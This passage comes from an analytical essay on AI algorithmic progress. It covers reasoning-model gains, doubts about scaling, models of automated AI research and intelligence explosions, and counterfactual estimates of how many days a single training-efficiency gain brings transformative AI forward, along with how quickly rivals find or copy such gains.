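Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much pretraining compute this replaced. They fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores in OpenAI's GPT series, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1. They then divided that figure by their estimate of the training compute for GPT-4o, which was probably o1's starting point. The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across their science and mathematics comparisons,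 it ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute.

They also compared two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer, so a tenfold gain would be roughly 3x from each.

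Part of the gain comes from longer thinking, which uses more compute every time the model answers a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and the compute-equivalent gain excludes these extra tokens because it measures only training compute. Ho and Berg also ignored other improvements in training, and their assumptions about which model OpenAI or Anthropic had started from may be wrong.

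The gain from reasoning depends heavily on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg looked at showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped with writing fiction or guessing a photograph's location. Ho and Berg suspect that tasks are harder to train for when a program can't easily check the answer, though they found exceptions.

The more recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is less precise. Patel and Han say reinforcement learning produced so many of the last two years' gains that the pace of pretraining is no longer the most important question for AI progress. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Nobody outside the companies can reliably quantify its contribution because, as Cunningham and colleagues note,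 scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

Reinforcement learning also depends on a good base model. Millidge points out that it began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn a reward some of the time. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer to learn from. If it succeeds once in 100, the chance rises to 47 per cent. Better pretraining can therefore let a model learn from problems that were previously too hard for it.

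Cheaper pretraining therefore also helps with what comes after it. So does cheaper text generation, because the model has to write all those attempts.

### Whether scaling lacks an ingredient

Some well-known researchers think that today's training methods will not produce human-level AI at any affordable scale. One reason is poor sample efficiency, meaning that models need far more examples than people to learn the same thing. Transformer's writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a teenager has spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, and was born with a brain shaped by evolution. But even a much smaller gap would matter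 for jobs in which few examples exist.

Another reason is the lack of continual learning. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. The model can use the text it is given, but it doesn't get better at a job over months as a new employee does.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. He proposes a network that predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. A robot using Meta's version of this idea moved objects it had never seen. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants systems to learn from their own experience without imitating human data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

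LeCun's and Silver's new companies have each raised more than $1 billion on the strength of these views, so neither man is a neutral judge. But researchers who expect scaling to work share some of their doubts. For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly interviewed experts who think scaled-up language models could reach AGI. Some interviewees thought this impossible without continual learning, and most saw a lack of original scientific insight as a major shortcoming. The second criticism may be out of date, because the interviews took place when people still did better than AI on tasks of more than a few hours.

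Millidge draws a similar conclusion from the money developers spend on experts. He thinks a model that needs people to demonstrate every skill in detail still lacks the core of what makes learning general. This moved him slightly towards expecting AGI later.

The case for scaling rests mostly on its past results. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The alternatives also need much more development. The head of Odyssey, a company that builds models of the visual world, compares today's general-purpose systems of this kind to GPT-2. To improve, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much harder to collect than text.

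Language models can also pick up new skills from the text they are working with, without changing their parameters. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this already takes far fewer examples than training does and could improve enough to substitute for continual learning. This kind of learning still has large weaknesses, and Forethought expects fixing them would require models to reason in internal representations instead of words.

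Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50 per cent. If he is right, cheaper pretraining may not be enough. It would make experiments on new ideas cheaper, but research on sample efficiency or continual learning would address the AGI bottleneck more directly. Such research could be useful even if scaling turned out to be enough. Developers are running short of good text, so a model that needed a tenth as much would still be valuable.

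### Tools that speed up research

Better data, reinforcement learning and any missing idea all come out of research, so a tool that speeds up research could help with all of them. How much it helps depends on the returns to research effort, usually written as r:

training efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)ʳ

Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is 1, efficiency doubles. If r is 1.4, it grows 2.6-fold.

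Suppose research effort grows threefold a year, r is 1, and a new tool permanently doubles what every researcher gets done. After two years, cumulative effort and efficiency are both about 1.9 times what they would have been without the tool. The tool eventually adds about as much as a single method with a 2x gain. By the same reasoning, a tool that makes researchers 10 per cent faster adds a 1.1x gain, which is less than Muon's.

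So research tools aren't automatically worth more than a good optimiser. They could be, because their effect can be much larger than 10 per cent and grows as the models behind them improve. The effect would be largest if AI systems took over the research entirely, since every gain in efficiency would then add to the research effort.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two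 researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and at r = 3 it takes 37 per cent less time. Forethought calls accelerating progress of this kind a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no additional hardware. It could not continue forever, since r has to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

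Estimates of r are uncertain and vary by field. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought's own guess for AI software is 1 to 4, which includes factors of up to two for post-training and for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Those factors are judgements, and without them the estimates range from below 1 to above it.

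#### The need for experiments

All these estimates come from a period when computing power grew quickly. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so even a million automated researchers would get little done without chips to run experiments on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments. If experiment compute and research labour are poor substitutes, adding labour alone will soon stop helping. The one attempt they cite to measure how well one substitutes for the other, by Whitfill and Wu, was inconclusive.

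Forethought replies that more efficient training lets the same chips run more experiments. It adds that automated researchers could find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Even so, Forethought lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware stays fixed.

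Small experiments are least reliable for exactly the methods that have mattered most, those whose gains grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which the developer needs more chips to raise it further. Forethought accepts a milder version of this in its 2026 paper. If algorithms would improve half as fast with constant training compute, r would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion.

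The same paper argues that a shortage of data would only slow progress. Today's developers improve their data by drawing on human experts, and an AI that surpassed those experts would have to create better examples itself. AI would also have to learn about new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations that taught today's models about the Transformer. Forethought thinks these problems would lengthen each step by about the same proportion. If each step took 50 per cent longer, steps of 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months would become 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months, and progress would still accelerate. This holds only if the percentage delay doesn't grow from one step to the next. Forethought also admits that a lack of data on skills such as research taste could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

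#### The evidence from 2026

The companies' own figures have risen sharply, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude, and its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions about how to proceed with AI research, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 Claude models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

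None of these is a measure of research progress. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the researcher would finish the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported about the same gains, 1.4x to 2x. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a 2025 experiment found that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower.

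Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit of log efficiency > 1

They set the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. The last number is the 6.5 from Epoch AI's index. The middle number, the increase in research productivity from each additional point on the index, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

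They estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it is probably getting stronger. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's staff gave the fourfold figure in a survey about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

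The conclusion also depends on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency grows 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent gain would be enough. But if researchers are only twice as productive, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain is about 4 per cent per point, which is below either threshold. On these numbers a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but the margin is uncomfortably small.

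Rapid progress alone would not settle whether training efficiency is still the main bottleneck. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving itself with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and can start to do so before anyone sees it accelerate.

An acceleration might also be short or narrow. AI tools are likely to help most where a program can check the result, as with a faster kernel, but kernels can only get so much faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that stall when the remaining obstacle is something AI does badly. Improving training data may suit AI tools better. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements in data are the kind an automated researcher could find by training models on different selections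 of text and comparing the results.

### Ranking the kinds of work

This table ranks these kinds of work by how much a typical success could shorten the path to transformative AI from 2026 onwards. The order is a judgement, because no study has measured them all on one scale.

| Kind of work | Evidence on size | What the rank assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools that automate AI research | Researchers report working 1.4x to 4x as productively | The help extends beyond coding, and experiments don't run short of compute |
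| 2. Reinforcement learning and reasoning | About 10x for early models on mathematics and science | The gains continue and spread to tasks that are hard to check |
| 3. Pretraining data | 12.0x over six years in small models | The gain survives in large models, and synthetic text can add to the supply |
| 4. Architecture and engineering for larger runs | 3.7x over six years for whole recipes in small models, and more at scale | Developers keep increasing training compute |
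| 5. Optimisers, kernels and lower precision | Usually less than 2x each | The gain carries over to frontier runs |

The top of the table depends on more uncertain assumptions than the bottom. Someone who distrusts the companies' self-reports should rank reinforcement learning first. If data quality matters much less in large models, architecture and engineering should rank above data.

The priority of sample efficiency and continual learning depends on whether scaling is enough. If it is, they are useful for saving data but optional. If Hassabis's one or two missing ideas exist and belong to these fields, finding them comes first, and the other work in the table is worth much less until someone does.

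A shortage of compute for experiments would change the order most. The first row would fall, because automated researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. Architecture, optimisers, lower precision and better hardware would all rise, because anything that makes a training run cheaper also makes an experiment cheaper. The sixth respondent's 2022 list, with data added to it, would then still be a good guide to what matters most.

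## How far a single gain moves the date

To estimate how much difference a piece of work makes, a forecaster needs two dates for transformative AI, one with the work and one without it.

A simple model gives a first answer. Suppose transformative AI arrives when a developer trains a model with a fixed amount of effective compute, T. The largest training run today uses E, and this grows by a factor of g every year. After t years the largest run uses E × gᵗ, so developers reach the threshold after

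t = ln(T/E) / ln(g)

A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of m multiplies effective compute by m from then on. If nobody else would have found it in time, developers reach the threshold sooner by

ln(m) / ln(g) years

The result is the time the field would normally take to improve by a factor of m. It doesn't depend on T or E, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how much compute transformative AI takes or how far away it is.

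Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency 3x, so g is 12. A gain of 1.1x then brings the date forward by 14 days, a gain of 1.4x (roughly what Muon achieves) by 49 days, and a gain of 2x by 102 days.

Those inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x for the growth in frontier training compute, and estimates of software progress vary much more. Compute growth could also slow. Some of it has come from longer training runs, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and on current trends developers will hit that limit around 2027. The leading companies have also expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which Epoch AI notes can't continue forever. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the supply. By Epoch AI's count, the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter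 grows 2.5x a year.

| Growth in effective compute | 1.1x gain | 1.4x gain | 2x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year (2x compute, 2x software) | 25 days | 89 days | 183 days |
| 7.5x a year (2.5x compute, 3x software) | 17 days | 61 days | 126 days |
| 12x a year (4x compute, 3x software) | 14 days | 49 days | 102 days |
| 50x a year (5x compute, 10x software) | 9 days | 31 days | 65 days |

A gain moves the date further when growth is slow, because the field would take longer to make the same improvement in other ways. But the logarithm keeps the differences modest. From the top row to the bottom, yearly growth rises more than twelvefold, while the number of days falls by less than a factor of three.

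### When others would find it anyway

The 49-day figure holds only if nobody else would have found the method before developers reach the threshold. Suppose a team finds a 1.4x gain in 2027, a rival would otherwise have found it in 2030, and developers reach the threshold in 2033. From 2027 to 2030, effective compute is 1.4 times what it would have been. After 2030, developers have the same methods and chips as they would have had without the team, so they reach the threshold on the same day and the direct shift is zero.

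The direct shift would still be zero if the rival had needed until 2032, because the length of the replication lag makes no difference unless the lag lasts until the threshold. If the rival would have found the method during the final 49 days, the shift is some part of those 49 days. In practice, the rival's deadline for finding the method is earlier than the threshold, because a developer needs the method before it starts the decisive training run, which may last for months.

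The expected direct shift is therefore

P × ln(m) / ln(g)

where P is the probability that nobody else finds the method in time. If P is 5 per cent, the 49 days become about 2.5.

P is also higher when the threshold is closer, so the same discovery matters more as transformative AI approaches. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance each year that somebody else finds the method, if nobody has yet. With the threshold one year away, P is 50 per cent and the expected shift is about 25 days. With the threshold five years away, P is about 3 per cent and the expected shift is a day and a half.

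### What an early discovery still changes

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). A critic in the comments argued that the work made no difference if other people would have done it anyway. The reply was that doing things sooner "matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. Both can be partly right. An early discovery may not directly change the date of transformative AI, but people can use the method before others would have found it, and some of what they do with it lasts beyond that point.

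One lasting effect of a discovery is that rivals can work on something else. If five people would have spent a year finding the same method, they can spend that year on other problems, but only if they hear about the discovery.

Other researchers can also build on a published method. If Keller Jordan had published Muon a year later, Moonshot's fix for larger models would probably have come later too. If nobody would otherwise have made a follow-up discovery in time, the formula can estimate that discovery's own direct effect in the same way.

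A better product can attract investment. One participant in the RLHF discussion guessed that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, or 2 to 5 per cent. Another guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. The formula gives a similar answer of 3 to 7 days, at a g of 12, if the money permanently bought 2 to 5 per cent more training compute.

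The effect of better models on research could eventually be larger than any of these. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates this feedback once AI has automated AI research. People still do much of the research today, but we can roughly estimate the current effect using figures from Cunningham and colleagues. A 1.4x gain is worth about 2.2 points on Epoch AI's index. If each point raises research productivity by 4 per cent, which is the lower estimate, research would go about 9 per cent faster.

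If the whole field had those better models for one extra year, and software progress rose in proportion, the date would move by about two weeks. If only one company had them, and it did a tenth of the field's research, the date would move by about a day and a half. Both estimates are high, because a developer has to train the better model before anyone can use it, and faster researchers may still have to wait for experiments. Still, a day and a half is comparable to the expected direct shift of 2.5 days, so an estimate that leaves out the indirect effects could be badly wrong.

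### The share-of-effort estimate

We can also estimate the gain from the researchers' share of total effort. Suppose 5,000 researchers are advancing the frontier, and five of them spend a year on a project. They contribute 0.1 per cent of that year's effort. If progress is proportional to effort, they bring the date forward by 0.1 per cent of a year, or about nine hours.

Nine hours is an upper limit because it is calculated as if all progress came from research. At a g of 12, software accounts for only 44 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and larger training runs account for the rest. Counting only software progress gives about four hours.

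The estimates of four hours and 49 days differ by a factor of about 300 because they describe teams with very different results. If 5,000 researchers together improve software 3x in a year, a team of five's proportional share is a gain of 1.0011x. A team that finds a 1.4x gain has achieved about 300 times its share. A 3x improvement can include only about three separate gains of 1.4x, so if the field consisted of a thousand teams of five, at most three could have such a year. The four-hour estimate is for a team picked at random before anyone knows its results, while the 49-day estimate is for one of those three teams after it has succeeded, and assumes that nobody else would have.

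The share-of-effort estimate suits routine work, such as tuning a kernel or searching for better hyperparameters, where several groups are pursuing the same improvement. If five researchers finish something that others would have finished a month later, the direct shift is probably zero, but the others can move on to their next task a month earlier. The estimate puts a value on the extra labour the field gains this way.

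The formula with P is better for a rare idea that a team has already found, because the value of an unusual result depends little on how many hours went into it. But it is hard to defend a particular value for P, because researchers may underestimate how many others are working on the same idea, especially when companies keep their results secret.

Even a team looking for a rare idea can expect to save about as much time as its share of the field's effort would suggest. An estimate discussed in the comments on *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* puts the chance of a breakthrough at 8 per cent a year, based on the number so far. If transformative AI were waiting only for this breakthrough, and all 5,000 researchers were equally likely to find it, a team of five would have a 0.008 per cent chance in a year. Success would save an average wait of 12.5 years, so the expected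 saving is 0.001 years, or about nine hours again. To justify a much higher estimate, a team needs a reason to think it is better placed than most to find the idea.

### How the estimates change under other assumptions

Transformative AI may arrive gradually rather than at a single threshold, and Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* models such a transition. His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. At a g of 12, that increase would take 3.7 years. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expects it to take about three, and his model includes AI's help with research along the way.

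In a gradual transition, a gain that nobody else would find still brings every milestone 49 days sooner. If others would find the gain later, with a replication lag of two years, only milestones within those two years come 49 days sooner as a direct result. Later milestones could still move a little, because reaching the early ones sooner may speed up research and investment.

The formula also fails if developers are waiting for a missing idea and not for more effective compute.

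Diminishing returns affect the share-of-effort estimate more. The formula in the previous section makes efficiency depend on cumulative research effort. With r at 1 and effort tripling every year, a year's work by the five researchers brings the date forward by a little over an hour if developers reach the threshold at the end of that year. If they reach it five years after the project starts, the same work brings the date forward by only about a minute, because the rest of the field will have done much more research by then. The estimate of nine hours is therefore far too high if the formula is right and the threshold is several years away.

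Extra researchers may also add less than a proportional amount of progress, even in the year they work. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers how much faster a past project would have gone with abundant cognitive labour, and what would still have slowed it. If a project spends most of its time waiting for training runs to finish, five more people without more chips will make little difference.

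Overlapping gains move the date by fewer days than their separate estimates suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues compared an LSTM with a modern Transformer, they measured a total gain about two thirds as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the separate gains predicted. If a 1.4x gain shrank by the same proportion, it would move the date by 33 days instead of 49. When they compared early and modern Transformers, they measured less than a quarter of the predicted gain. At that ratio, the 1.4x gain would move the date by 11 days.

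The relevant value of m is the one for the training run that crosses the threshold. A method that saves more at larger scale could be worth more than its first published figure suggests. A kernel for a chip that developers retire before that run has no direct value, even if nobody else ever wrote a better one for that chip.

A company might also keep the gain to itself. If it is already in the lead, a 1.4x gain gets it to the threshold 49 days sooner, and the date moves by the full 49 days. If it is three months behind the leader, the same gain doesn't change the date, because the leader still gets there first. A 2x gain would save it 102 days, enough to overtake the leader and move the date by about 11 days. Secrecy makes others less likely to copy the method, but it also reduces the number of developers whose progress matters.

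### Credit that adds up to more than the total

Many gains depend on several contributions. Suppose a new optimiser works in large runs only with another team's stability fix, the two together give a 1.4x gain, and nobody else would find either in time. If either were missing, transformative AI would come 49 days later. Each team's counterfactual significance is therefore 49 days, which adds up to 98, although the two teams together moved the date by only 49.

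The total can also be too small. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If one of them had not invented it, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. He applies the same reasoning to ten people who each copy the language model GPT-2 and release it. If the first release does all the harm, none of the ten makes a difference individually.

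Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing credit. Each contributor's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. The shares always add up to the total. The optimiser team and the stability team would get about 25 days each, and each of the ten GPT-2 copiers would get a tenth of the harm. In another of his examples, an organisation has one job that produces 100 units of value and three equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.33, even though the job would be filled without any one of them.

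The Shapley value is the wrong measure for estimating a date, though. Two teams that independently find the same 1.4x gain would also get about 25 days each, the same as the two teams that needed each other. But the date doesn't move if one of the independent teams stops work, while it moves by 49 days if one of the teams that needed each other stops. Only the counterfactual comparison captures that difference. It also requires much less information, because calculating the Shapley value means estimating what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved.

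Sempere's stronger argument concerns groups making choices. Suppose twenty people can either join a project that needs all of them and produces 100 units, or work alone and produce 10 units each. If each assumes that the other nineteen will join, each calculates a counterfactual impact of 100 from joining, so they all join and produce 100 units instead of 200. A group can avoid this mistake without Shapley values by comparing its joint options directly. Likewise, a laboratory deciding whether to pursue a research programme should estimate the effect of the whole programme, because adding up its researchers' separate estimates could count the same days several times.

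One participant in the RLHF discussion raised the same problem, objecting that if ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion of investment, so did many other causes, and their effects would add up to far more than investment actually varies. Someone later pointed out that the numbers could be consistent, because the squares of independent variations add. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion.

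### Published estimates for single projects

In a footnote to the RLHF post, Christiano makes a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, but not the top 10. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three years is 3.3 days. The estimate also leaves room for other people's contributions, since a hundred people contributing 0.3 per cent each would account for 30 per cent of the field's progress.

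Estimates for ChatGPT are larger. One participant in the discussion guessed that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, and another guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks. The second participant assumed that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and included a small chance of a much larger effect on competition between companies. It is also hard to define the alternative to compare against. Some commenters attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to RLHF and others to its free and convenient chat interface, so even where they agreed about ChatGPT's effect, they disagreed about how much of it to credit to RLHF research.

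*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation that its author discussed on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a much smaller project, a tool that an engineer was building to automate part of coding. The author assumed that the work would take 400 hours, a fifth of a working year. The author estimated that the project would shorten the lives of existing people by about 17 years in total, or about 370 hours of life for every hour of work, by bringing forward AI that might kill them.

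Seventeen years spread over 8 billion people is about 0.07 seconds each. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the AI killed everyone, and the project changed only the date, the implied shift would be about 0.7 seconds. The seventeen-year figure also includes an increase in the risk itself, so the shift could be smaller. By contrast, the share-of-effort estimate for a fifth of a year's work among 5,000 frontier researchers is about 21 minutes.

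Much of that gap may come from the choice of comparison group. The author wanted to know the effect of a typical small AI project, and most such projects never influence a frontier model. One commenter objected that the reasoning would apply to any improvement in computing and that nothing showed this particular tool would speed up AI. For a coding tool, the most useful evidence would be whether researchers at the leading companies were likely to use it and how much time it would save them over their existing tools.

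Revising a forecasting model can move the date much further than a single gain does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates when AI will reach several milestones, including fully automating coding. Improvements to the model moved its median date for that milestone by roughly three to five years from the team's April 2025 forecast, mostly because the team changed how it modelled the automation of AI research. New evidence about AI progress changed the team's views less. Three years is about 22 times as long as the 49 days from a 1.4x gain.

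Nobody could therefore detect the effect of one optimiser by watching forecasts change. A forecaster could still run such a model twice, with and without the gain, and compare the dates. An error that moves both dates by the same three years wouldn't affect the difference between them, but an error in how the model represents the automation of research would, because that representation determines how much an early gain speeds up later discoveries.

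## How quickly others find or copy a gain

A gain's estimated effect can fall from 49 days to two or three if somebody else would have found it in time, so P needs a careful estimate. Other developers can obtain a gain in three ways. They can discover the method independently. They can copy it from a publication or learn it from a former employee of the inventor's company. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a model that already benefits from the method.

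Only independent discovery suggests that the original work made no difference. Copying and distillation depend on that work, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without it. Fast copying can even make a discovery matter more. A company well behind the leader doesn't move the date by keeping a 1.4x gain secret, but if it publishes the method, the leader can use it and the date can move by up to 49 days.

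### Discoveries made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary components, somebody will put them together.

In 1961, the sociologist of science Robert Merton argued that it is normal for more than one researcher to make the same discovery independently. In his view, many discoveries are credited to only one person because rivals gave up when they read the announcement, and nobody recorded how close they had come.

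Famous duplicates are a selected sample, because quarrels over priority leave letters and lawsuits for historians to find, while discoveries made by only one person do not. The list also doesn't show what share of discoveries are duplicated. Its 148 duplicates would be about half of 300 important discoveries, but only 1 per cent of 15,000. Duplicates may also be undercounted because of the abandoned work Merton described, and nobody knows whether that error is larger than the one from selection.

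Independent discoveries of the same result can also come decades apart. Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them only in 1900. If an AI gain had a similar 34-year lag, someone who expects transformative AI within ten years could not assume that others would have found the gain by then anyway.

History therefore can't supply a value for P, but a simple model shows what a forecaster would need to know. Suppose n groups could find the method, each has a probability h of doing so in any year, and the threshold is t years away. Then:

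P = (1 − h)^(n × t)

If five other groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance per year of finding or copying a gain, the chance that none of them does so within three years is 3.5 per cent, compared with 51 per cent if there is only one other group.

The formula assumes the groups search independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and share blind spots. If there is a 20 per cent chance that all the groups miss the idea for the full three years, P for the five groups rises from 3.5 to 23 per cent. Doubling the number of groups would then barely reduce it.

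### Four cases in AI

Google researchers published the Transformer in June 2017. Barnett estimates that training all the models for the paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is less than six days' work at peak speed. Plenty of other groups could have afforded that much compute, but people disagree about whether one of them would soon have developed the Transformer.

Paul Christiano and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 about how AI advances. Christiano thinks it advances mostly through many small contributions. Researchers were already combining attention with LSTMs before the Transformer, which he described as roughly the same design with the LSTM removed. If he is right, someone else would probably have taken that step before long. Yudkowsky thinks few people try the ideas that look obvious afterwards, which would allow a long delay before others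 found them. He also expected more jumps as large as the Transformer. Neither estimated the delay in years, and Christiano conceded that the Transformer's large gain was evidence against his view.

Another participant in the debate thought the field would clearly have stalled without the Transformer, because LSTMs stopped benefiting much from extra parameters at around 100 million and no better recurrent network had appeared by 2021. Christiano replied that this depends on what researchers would have worked on instead. He has a good point, because after 2017 many of the people who might have improved recurrent networks were working on Transformers. By 2026 Moonshot was using layers with a fixed-size state, alongside ordinary attention, in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its researchers could learn from the Transformer, but their success makes a permanent plateau hard to believe. A delay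 of a few years seems more likely than one of a decade.

Kaplan and colleagues published their advice on model size in January 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in March 2022 with its Chinchilla paper. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes says the correction probably took this long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. He thinks the discovery came "pretty soon" after the mistake began to matter.

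OpenAI described GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, in May 2020. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer following the old rule would already have wasted almost three quarters of its compute at a twentieth of that scale. At least one company could therefore have used the correction nearly two years before it came. DeepMind's experiments took about a third as much compute as GPT-3, so few others could have run them. One of those few may have found the mistake privately, which would make the true lag shorter.

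OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

Rivals were probably already close. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. But rivals also learned from o1 that the approach worked, which made it much less risky to devote compute to it. The four months therefore reflect both independent work and copying. Without OpenAI's announcement, rivals would have needed longer, though probably not many years.

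Keller Jordan and colleagues, working outside the large laboratories, published the optimiser Muon in 2024. Shampoo, a closely related optimiser, dates from 2018. Researchers at Google published a version of Shampoo for large-scale training in 2020, and researchers at Meta released another in 2023, but almost every developer of language models kept using Adam. The large companies therefore already knew the main idea, and Jordan and colleagues added a simpler way to use it. The experiments were also cheap, so another group could well have found Muon.

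A rival can cancel the effect of a discovery by finding a different method that saves as much compute. Qiu and colleagues measured a gain of about 1.4x from each of Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. SOAP and Shampoo are imperfect substitutes for Muon because they use more memory, but without Muon, developers would probably have adopted one of them or something similar within a few years. When estimating P, a forecaster should count every group working on the problem, including those pursuing different solutions.

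### Who could have run the experiments

Barnett provides data on how many groups would have had enough compute to make a discovery. His catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 lists the compute used in each original paper, along with the paper's sector and country. This table shows seven of the innovations.

| Innovation | Year | Origin | Compute for experiments (FLOP) |
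|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | University, Germany | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | Company, US | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | Company, China | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | University, US | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
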